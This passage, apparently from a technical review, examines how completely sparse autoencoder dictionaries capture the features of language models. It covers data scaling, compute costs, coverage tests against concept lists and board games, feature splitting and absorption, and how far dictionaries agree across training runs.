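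The effective number discounts repetition. If the buffer holds $U$ activations and the SAE trains on $N$ in total, it repeats each one $R = N/U - 1$ times after the first pass, and

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, repeated activations count almost as much as new ones. When $R$ is much larger, further passes add almost nothing, and the whole run is equivalent to about $1 + R^*$ passes of new data. The fit gives an $R^*$ of about 24 for the 16k dictionary but only 8 for the 128k one, so the larger dictionary benefits less from repetition.

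At the largest budget, the SAE with the 128k dictionary makes 128 passes over a buffer of 10 million activations, but $N_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 90 million and the data penalty is 0.051. With 160 million activations and eight passes, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 910 million and the penalty is 0.017, close to the 0.015 for entirely new data. The larger buffer therefore needs one-eighth of the storage that entirely new data would, with almost no loss in reconstruction. For the 16k dictionary, the reduction in storage is 64-fold.

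The formula predicts well within the grid. When the researchers fitted it to only the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted the middle budget with a typical error of 0.003. A fit to the three smaller dictionaries predicted the 128k dictionary well at the largest budget, but less well at smaller budgets, where the 128k dictionary was undertrained. The levelling-off also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, with other kinds of SAE, and on mathematical text and Python code. The main weakness is that each point comes from a single training run, so there are no error bars.

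I would be more cautious about the ceiling.

For entirely new data at the largest budget, the formula gives explained variance of 0.660, 0.685, 0.702 and 0.715 for the four dictionaries, which is too high for the smallest and too low for the largest. The measured gains therefore shrink more slowly than the formula predicts. If each doubling kept adding about 77% of the previous gain, as in the table, explained variance would level off near 0.775.

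The ceiling also applies only to 32 active latents. At that sparsity, the 128k dictionary leaves 0.280 of the variance unexplained, and according to the fit, a larger dictionary could reduce that by at most 0.040. In a separate test, a JumpReLU SAE with 32k latents and about 100 active per token explained 0.763 of the variance, slightly more than the fitted limit for 32 active latents.

### Features that never appear in the training data

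Repeating activations cannot help an SAE learn a feature that is absent from the buffer. If a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, $U$ independently sampled activations all lack it with probability $(1-p)^U$, which is approximately $e^{-pU}$ for a rare feature.

| Frequency of the feature | 20 million activations | 160 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million tokens | 14% chance of absence | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
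| 1 in 100 million | 82% | 20% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 98% | 85% | 28% |

The real chances are probably worse. Koriagin and colleagues caution that activations from the same text are correlated, so the calculation is no guarantee of how much data an SAE needs. An obscure name may occur ten times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If a feature always came in groups of ten, the 14% in the table would become 82%. An SAE is also unlikely to learn a direction from a single occurrence.

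Explained variance can therefore level off before the buffer is large enough to include rare features. For the 16k dictionary, it levels off at 20 million activations, and a buffer of that size would usually contain no example of a feature found on one token in 100 million. The test set of one million tokens would almost never contain one either, so leaving the feature out of the dictionary would almost never affect the measured result. This hardly matters for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, which has no room for such rare features, but a buffer chosen by explained variance could be far too small for a map that aims to be complete.

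The researchers also checked other measures of quality at the 640-million budget. Automated interpretability scores stayed high throughout, but the 32k and 64k dictionaries needed 160 million activations to come close to their best scores, more than they needed for explained variance. For the same two dictionaries, more varied data worsened feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one handles instead. None of these measures counts the features that a dictionary lacks.

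### Larger language models and other layers

The activations of larger language models are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models with the GPT-4 design and found that, with 32 latents active at a time, SAEs for larger models needed more total latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error less. Similarly, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with 32k latents explained up to 0.796 of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.743 in Qwen3-8B.

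Published suites don't increase the dictionary size to match any such law. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 latents per dimension of the residual stream for all its dense models, which use all their weights on every token. This gives 32k latents for a model with 2 billion parameters and 80k for one with 27 billion. The ratio is a convention, and there is no reason to expect the two dictionaries to be equally complete.

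The curves also vary between layers of the same model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate curve to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The benefit of a larger dictionary was high at the first layer, low in the middle, and high again about five sixths of the way through. The GPT-4 law comes from a layer at that relative depth, and its exponent for 50 active latents, 0.181, is within about 0.03 of the Gemma values there. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, the law describes one of the layers where extra latents help most, and they could help less at a middle layer, like the one Anthropic mapped in Claude 3 Sonnet.

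Zaher and colleagues link these differences to the curvature of the set of activations at each layer, but most layers in their data have SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. The larger SAEs also had different training budgets from the smaller ones.

A larger dictionary can even do worse than a smaller one. He et al. trained SAEs with 16k and 65k latents on Qwen3-1.7B. On the attention output of one early layer, the larger SAE explained relatively little of the variance, which they tentatively attribute to feature splitting and harder optimisation. Harder optimisation must be at least part of the cause, because the larger SAE could always match the smaller one by copying its latents and leaving the rest unused. A worse result therefore means that training failed to find an available solution.

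### The compute cost of a full map

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought that mapping every layer completely would take much more compute than training the model, and that the field therefore needed far more efficient algorithms. This was an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because they had no estimate of how many features there were.

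The size of the SAEs makes the judgement plausible. Llama-3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers each, so an SAE with 33.6 million latents would need an encoder with about 137 billion weights, 17 times as many as the language model has. A full map would need an SAE at least this large at every layer.

Google DeepMind reports that training Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, for dictionaries that average about 75,000 latents. Widening them all to 33.6 million latents would take about 450 times as much compute, even with no additional data, or nearly 70 times as much as training the model. Gemma Scope has SAEs at several levels of sparsity for each part of the model, so training just one SAE for each part would take less compute, but probably still several times as much as training the model. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data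 and trained more than a trillion SAE parameters, but no single-layer dictionary had more than about a million latents.

Several groups have since reduced the compute that SAEs need. Templeton and colleagues had suggested a mixture of experts, a design in which each input passes through only part of a network. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) built one in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. A small router sends each activation to one of several smaller SAEs, so the others need no computation for that token. On GPT-2 small, this often reached the same error as a standard SAE with about a tenth of the compute. With the same total number of latents, though, its error was higher, probably because several of the smaller SAEs had to learn the same feature.

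Other savings concern different parts of the cost:

- Reusing stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues recommend, saves storage and runs of the language model. The SAE still needs the same number of training steps, and for very wide dictionaries those steps dominate the cost.
- McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs to chat models by starting from the ones for the base models instead of training new ones. For dictionaries that span several layers, they used specialised code whose cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.
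- *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stores fewer decoder weights. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, a slower search that chooses active latents one at a time recovered much of the quality lost with the trained encoder, so part of the saving in storage comes back as extra computation.

A tenfold saving is substantial but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude, and the evidence for it comes from a very small model. The savings on storage and data don't remove the largest resource requirement of a very wide SAE either, so none of this work overturns the 2024 judgement.

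### Why the loss curve does not count features

Dictionary size, alive latents and distinct features are easy to confuse. Researchers choose the dictionary size, and the number of alive latents depends partly on how they train the dictionary. Better training could have raised the number of alive latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary without any change to Claude. Only the number of distinct features would depend on the language model alone, and none of the sweeps measures it.

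The number of alive latents can overstate the number of distinct features because some latents are near-duplicates. In the SAEs that Mudide and colleagues built, 5 to 10% of latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent, compared with none in a standard TopK SAE. Adding up latents across layers introduces more duplicates. McDougall and colleagues combined latents from SAEs at different layers and had to filter out many that represented more or less the same concept.

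The loss doesn't fill the gap, because rare features barely affect it. Imagine a million features, each present on one token in ten million and each responsible for 10% of the variation on those tokens. Together they account for

$$10^6 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

of the total variance. A dictionary that lacked all million of them would lose one percentage point of explained variance, less than the gain from doubling the Llama dictionary from 64k to 128k latents.

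Measurements of real SAEs show a similar imbalance. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the latents of three TopK SAEs by their average squared activation, which is closely related to how much each contributes to the reconstruction. In the middle of the ranking, the values fell roughly as a power law with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and at the end they fell even faster. With an exponent of −1.1, the average squared activation of the 10,000th latent is about 1/160 that of the 100th.

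The loss can also improve without recovering any new features, because a larger dictionary may use its extra latents for finer versions of common features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that this can happen in theory when features are curved, but whether it happens in real models is unresolved.

At large dictionary sizes, it might be hard to judge from the loss what additional latents represent. The Llama formula predicts that, with unlimited data, a dictionary of about 1.3 million latents would be within 0.01 of the ceiling on explained variance. Expanding it to 33.6 million would raise explained variance by only 0.008, whether the 32 million extra latents represented new concepts, split old ones or mostly duplicated each other. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the dictionary sizes used to fit the formula, but the difficulty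 does not depend on the exact numbers.

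## Checks against lists of known concepts

A map can reconstruct activations well and still lack many rare features, so researchers also test coverage directly. They take a list of concepts the model has been shown to use correctly and look for a latent that matches each one.

### How the 2024 test worked

Templeton and colleagues ran this test on their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they followed three steps:

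1. They gave Claude a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the final token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a description of what each one responds to.
3. A person read the descriptions and judged whether any of them specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

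In the last step, a description could pass or fail on a small difference in wording. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but the same description with "especially" instead of "such as" barely passed.

The procedure misses a dedicated latent that ranks sixth or has a poor description. It can also count a latent that responds to this one prompt but not to most other mentions of the concept.

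### The London boroughs

When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so roughly 13 had no latent that passed the test.

This is strong evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, and it does not require an estimate of how many features Claude has in total. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that the model contains many more features than they found, and that larger SAEs might extract them. This inference assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each borough, but Claude could know all the boroughs without separate features for them.

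A model can also identify a concept by combining broader features. In the researchers' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Similarly, five yes-or-no properties are enough to tell 32 boroughs apart, because $2^5 = 32$. An SAE with latents for those five properties could therefore capture which borough a text mentions without having a latent for any borough.

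### The frequency threshold

The team then examined which concepts get a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged from common to very rare. To estimate how often each concept occurred, they searched for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as "lead".

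In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was similar across categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew. For each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{F_{\text{alive}}}$$

Here $p_{50}$ is the frequency, in occurrences per token, at which half the concepts have a latent.

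| Total latents | Alive latents | $1/F_{\text{alive}}$ | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.03 million | $9.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 11.7 million | $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Once in 12 million tokens |

A city whose name occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably lack a latent in the smallest dictionary and have one in the largest. The chance of having a latent rose gradually with a concept's frequency, along an S-shaped curve. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

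If the pattern continues, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, 85 times as many as Anthropic's largest has. Even with no dead latents, its encoder would have about 4 trillion weights for activations the size of Llama-3.1 8B's.

A dictionary that large would also need more training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute would then grow with the square of the dictionary size, about 7,200-fold. The convergence law Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 would give an increase of only about 1,500-fold, but that covers only the compute needed for the reconstruction error to level off, which may not be enough to learn the rarest features.

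The extrapolation makes several assumptions:

- The pattern has to hold well beyond the range that the researchers tested, which ends at 12 million alive latents.
- One-word names have to be representative of other concepts. Nobody can count occurrences of deception or sarcasm by searching for a word.
- The count of alive latents has to be accurate. In Anthropic's ten-million-token test, a latent active on one token in 12 million has a better than 40% chance of being counted as dead, so the true number for the largest dictionary may be higher.

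It is unclear why the threshold is so close to one over the number of alive latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it is connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a population is about $1/n$ as frequent as the first. Suppose that features follow this law, that the most common one is present on nearly every token, and that an SAE learns features strictly in order of frequency. An SAE with $N$ alive latents would then learn the $N$ most common features, and the rarest of these would have a frequency of about $1/N$. These three assumptions would explain the result, but the researchers tested none of them.

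### Whose training data matters

The researchers also could not tell whether the threshold came from Claude or from the SAEs. They trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's own training data, so the same names were rare in both. Claude may have seen some names too rarely to form features for them, or it may have the features but the SAEs saw too few examples to learn them. The team describes checking Claude's knowledge only for the boroughs, so the frequency results fit either explanation.

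More suitable training text for the SAE would help only in the second case. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes this approach, using specialized SAEs to capture rare concepts in a particular domain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also treats gaps in the SAE's training data as a separate cause of failure. It warns that a specialized SAE may outperform a general one because of its data rather than its design.

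A direct test would keep the language model fixed and vary how often a concept appears in the SAE's training text. If the SAE learned latents for rare concepts once that text included enough examples, the model must already have represented those concepts.

### Board games

Board games offer a more complete list of concepts than place names do, because a program can work out what is on every square after every move. The standard test case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. The model's input is only the sequence of moves.

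Researchers can nevertheless read the board from the model's activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. For each square, a probe predicts whether it is empty, holds the current player's disc, or holds the opponent's disc. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), such probes were 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the directions the probes used and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than chance. The model therefore seems to have a single linear representation of the board, and we might expect a good SAE to find it.

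Early results were poor. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 test that found good detectors for only 9 of 180 board-state properties. A follow-up that used an earlier layer and a slightly different SAE raised the number to 33.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, ran a much larger test, with more than 500 SAEs for OthelloGPT and as many for a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games. Their list had one property for every combination of square and piece, which gave 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. They scored each latent as a detector of each property with

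$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's activations on which the property holds (its specificity) and $R$ is the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent is active (its sensitivity). Their coverage score takes the best latent's $F_1$ for each property and averages over the list. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the properties have perfect detectors, or that every property has a mediocre one.

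A second score, board reconstruction, uses the latents together. The researchers labelled each latent with every property that held at least 95% of the time when that latent was active. They then predicted the board by combining the labels of all active latents and calculated the $F_1$ of the prediction.

| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
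|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores shows that, in practice too, a missing latent does not imply missing information. Few properties have a single latent that detects them well, but the latents together recover most of the board. This happens when a latent responds to a particular arrangement of pieces. Such a latent reliably indicates that each of those pieces is present, but it misses the same pieces in other arrangements. A latent that is always right when it activates, but activates in only 35% of the cases where the property holds, has an $F_1$ of 0.52.

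The Othello coverage figure probably needs a correction. Cao and colleagues reran the tests on eight kinds of SAE and point out that the scoring method averages over 192 properties, although only 128 of them can score above zero, so no SAE can exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table was calculated this way, the average over the 128 usable properties is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above the limit, so it must have been calculated differently, and the gap between SAEs and probes is probably smaller than it looks.

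In these tests, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored better on their measures than SAEs with 4,096, even though the two sizes did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity. Cao and colleagues compared SAEs for the same layer of the same model, with the same number of latents and similar L0, and board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A low score can therefore result from the SAE alone.

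OthelloGPT may also represent some parts of the board less accurately than others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that training puts less pressure on a model to represent squares that do not affect which moves are legal, and cites evidence that OthelloGPT's representation of the board is fragile. But probes are 99.4% accurate on ordinary random games, so uneven representation can explain only a small part of the SAEs' shortfall on those games.

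### Matching latents to labelled images

Lists of concepts compiled by hand allow similar tests outside games. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the latents with human labels for the features of birds and for everyday objects.

A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so a search for the best match is more likely to find a latent that fits a label by accident. The researchers found that even untrained SAEs scored higher as they grew, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score. They also allowed up to three latents to represent a concept jointly, which consistently gave better matches than a single latent. All the SAEs still scored well below linear probes.

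To check whether the matches were real, the team used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast was plain or spotted. A latent for spots should switch on when the spots appear. For one kind of SAE trained on the bird pictures, matches with the labels improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to these edits peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. A better score against a list can therefore come from latents that track something merely correlated with the concept. The 2024 test on Claude is less prone to accidental matches because a latent's description had to include the concept.

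### When a latent exists but misses cases

Finding a latent for a concept does not show that the latent activates whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had found this hard to measure without a fair sample of relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write the sample. They gave the model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They did not give the model a description of the latent, so an inaccurate description could not lower the score.

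In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents tested scored well. But of 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Feature absorption is one known cause.

Poorly written passages do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges rated 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent, along with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's usual text, compared with 83% of the real examples.

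Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Larger dictionaries seem to cover more concepts but detect each one less reliably. Before averaging, Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or often failed on shortened passages. These filters removed 51% of the sampled latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The latents for rare concepts, which are the main reason to build a large dictionary, remain mostly untested.

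### Concepts missing from the list

A coverage score depends on the list as much as on the map. Because of the frequency threshold, a list of countries would probably score far higher than the list of boroughs did, and a list of obscure villages far lower. The 60% score therefore can't be used to estimate how many features Claude has in total, for example by dividing the 12 million alive latents by 60% to get 20 million.

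The concepts on a list can also differ from the model's own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared an SAE's learned concepts with the human concept "tokens that start with a given letter". In the most common case, the SAE's concept included almost all of these tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the human one, because it was roughly "tokens with the letter near the start". A test that checked only for missed tokens would have counted this as a success.

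Even the 192 combinations of square and contents in Othello may be the wrong units to look for. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts that the model combines. Cao and colleagues trained a probe with this structure that had 58% as many parameters as ordinary probes. It reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary probes. If the model works this way, an SAE could describe it correctly without having a separate latent for each combination.

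The most serious limit is that researchers cannot list concepts they have not thought of. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. Some of their chess latents responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and these earn no credit for that when scored against a list of pieces on squares.

OthelloGPT also shows how easily people can choose the wrong categories. Researchers first labelled the discs black or white, and needed nonlinear classifiers to read the board. Linear probes worked once they relabelled the discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. They could find these labels because they already knew the rules of the game. Language models have no equivalent set of rules to work from, and a map's coverage score doesn't fall when the map lacks a concept that people have no name for.

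## Comparing dictionaries with each other and with random networks

Comparisons of SAE dictionaries for the same model show that larger dictionaries contain new concepts but also divide, combine and redefine the entries of smaller ones. Two dictionaries of the same size can differ in more than half of their entries. The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet is consistent with an SAE learning features in order of frequency, but these comparisons show that a larger dictionary is not simply a smaller one with rarer entries added.

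### Feature splitting

The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco. In its place, the middle one has two latents and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific, a pattern called feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes near the same spot in activation space. The smallest dictionary has no such latents there, and its nearest ones seem unrelated.

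The largest dictionary has about eleven times as many alive latents as the smallest. If every latent had split the way the San Francisco one did, splitting would account for the whole increase, and the larger dictionary would contain no new subjects. The earthquake latents show that this isn't the case, but two hand-picked examples aren't enough to determine how much of the growth is splitting.

Bricken and colleagues had already described splitting in 2023, in a one-layer model. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and their dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the team noticed it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

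The split between the digit and letter latents reflects a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another digit token. The digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries describe the same features more coarsely. On that view, a small dictionary summarises the full set, and finding the "correct" size matters less than it might seem. But they also found that the refinement did not form a simple branching tree, because latents from one dictionary could merge as well as split in the next.

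### Feature absorption

Splitting does little harm if the narrower latents together cover everything the original did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both can combine them into a good detector for words starting with either form of the letter.

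The same researchers found a worse kind of splitting. They chose spelling as their test because the right answer is never in doubt. Their prompts showed the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, and looked for latents from Gemma Scope that did the same job. No SAE matched the probes. One case shows why:

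1. In an SAE for layer 3, one latent seems to detect words that start with S. Its $F_1$ score is 0.81.
2. This latent is inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly.
3. A latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction has only about a fifth as much in common with the probe's S direction as the main latent's does, but its value is about five times as high. It therefore adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.
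4. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. When they first removed the S component from that latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The "short" latent has absorbed the general feature. The model still has the information that "short" starts with S, but the latent that appears to track this property is off.

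Absorption lowers the training loss, which is why it happens. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Every token "short" has both features, so its activation is $s + t$, while other words with S have the activation $s$. Suppose that the "short" latent absorbs a fraction $\delta$ of the general feature:

| | Encoder weights | Direction | Value on "short" | Value on other S words |
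|---|---|---|---|---|
| S latent | $s - \delta t$ | $s$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 |
| "Short" latent | $t$ | $t + \delta s$ | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "short" is

$$(1 - \delta)\, s + (t + \delta s) = s + t$$

which is exact whatever the value of $\delta$, and so is the reconstruction of the other words. Only the sparsity penalty changes. With the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, which multiplies each value by the length of its direction, the cost of the token "short" is

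$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, which leaves out the length factor, it falls from 2 to 1. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents also benefits, because absorption frees one of them for something else. The loss does not penalize the S latent for failing to respond to "short".

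Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

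Spelling may be an unusually bad case, since so many latents respond to a single word and every word has a first letter. Whether a latent for deception has similar gaps is unknown, but the argument about the loss applies to any general feature that always accompanies a more specific one. Adding a latent for a particular kind of lie could make an existing latent for lying less complete. The passages that activate the general latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

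### Stitching one dictionary into another

A latent for Alcatraz could be called a finer version of "San Francisco" or a new concept, and the choice is partly a matter of words. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* replaces this judgement with a measurement. The researchers add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covers that information and the combined SAE adds it twice, so they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

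They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their directions. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

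By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So the smaller dictionary's error comes partly from missing some features altogether.

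The remaining 879 latents could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. The researchers moved from one dictionary to the next in two stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. Both stages reduced the error on average. Adding latents increased the number active per token, while swapping reduced it because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents.

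The 43% figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose after looking at the data; for Gemma Scope they used 0.4. More importantly, both groups exist at every step they examined, so a larger dictionary both refines a smaller one and extends it.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, so they looked more like combinations than fragments. The researchers explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each of three colours and three shapes has six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the L1 penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to 1.41, the same saving as in absorption. The larger dictionary then has a lower loss but no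 separate latents for "blue" and "square".

### Breaking latents into smaller parts

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. The same study did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. The researchers trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it described each direction with an average of four of its own latents.

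The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts representing science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into parts representing mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of the parts and tried to pick the original latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

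The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the parts with the most similar latents from such an SAE reduced the meta-SAE's performance only a little.

They conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. The small dictionaries are incomplete and the large ones contain compound features, so no single size meets all three conditions. They advise trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

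The evidence for incompleteness seems to me stronger than the evidence for compounds. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variation in the directions, so it misses nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. And by Bricken and colleagues' reasoning, related features should have similar directions even if each is a separate unit, because the model uses them in similar ways. A true Einstein feature might well lie near the model's features for physicists and Germans. The decomposition shows that the direction has recognisable parts, but it doesn't show that the model computes only with those parts.

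### The same data with different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs of the same size, so size could not explain any differences between them. They trained each model's SAEs on the same activations in the same order, and varied only the random initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

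Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Similarities fell into two distinct groups, so the unmatched latents were not just slightly below the threshold. Pairs in the lower group usually had unrelated meanings.

Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some latents that appeared in only one SAE also had descriptions that scored highly, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single training run therefore probably misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

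Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many SAEs they added.

Agreement depends heavily on the method. It rose with longer training and fell with more latents or more active latents per token. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found more than 90% in common. The 30% figure therefore doesn't hold for all dictionaries, but the newer and larger ones agree less.

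Agreement between dictionaries also requires more data than good reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Yet at 25 million, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. In two of the three matched pairs the paper shows, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights. Agreement might have been even lower with independent initial weights.

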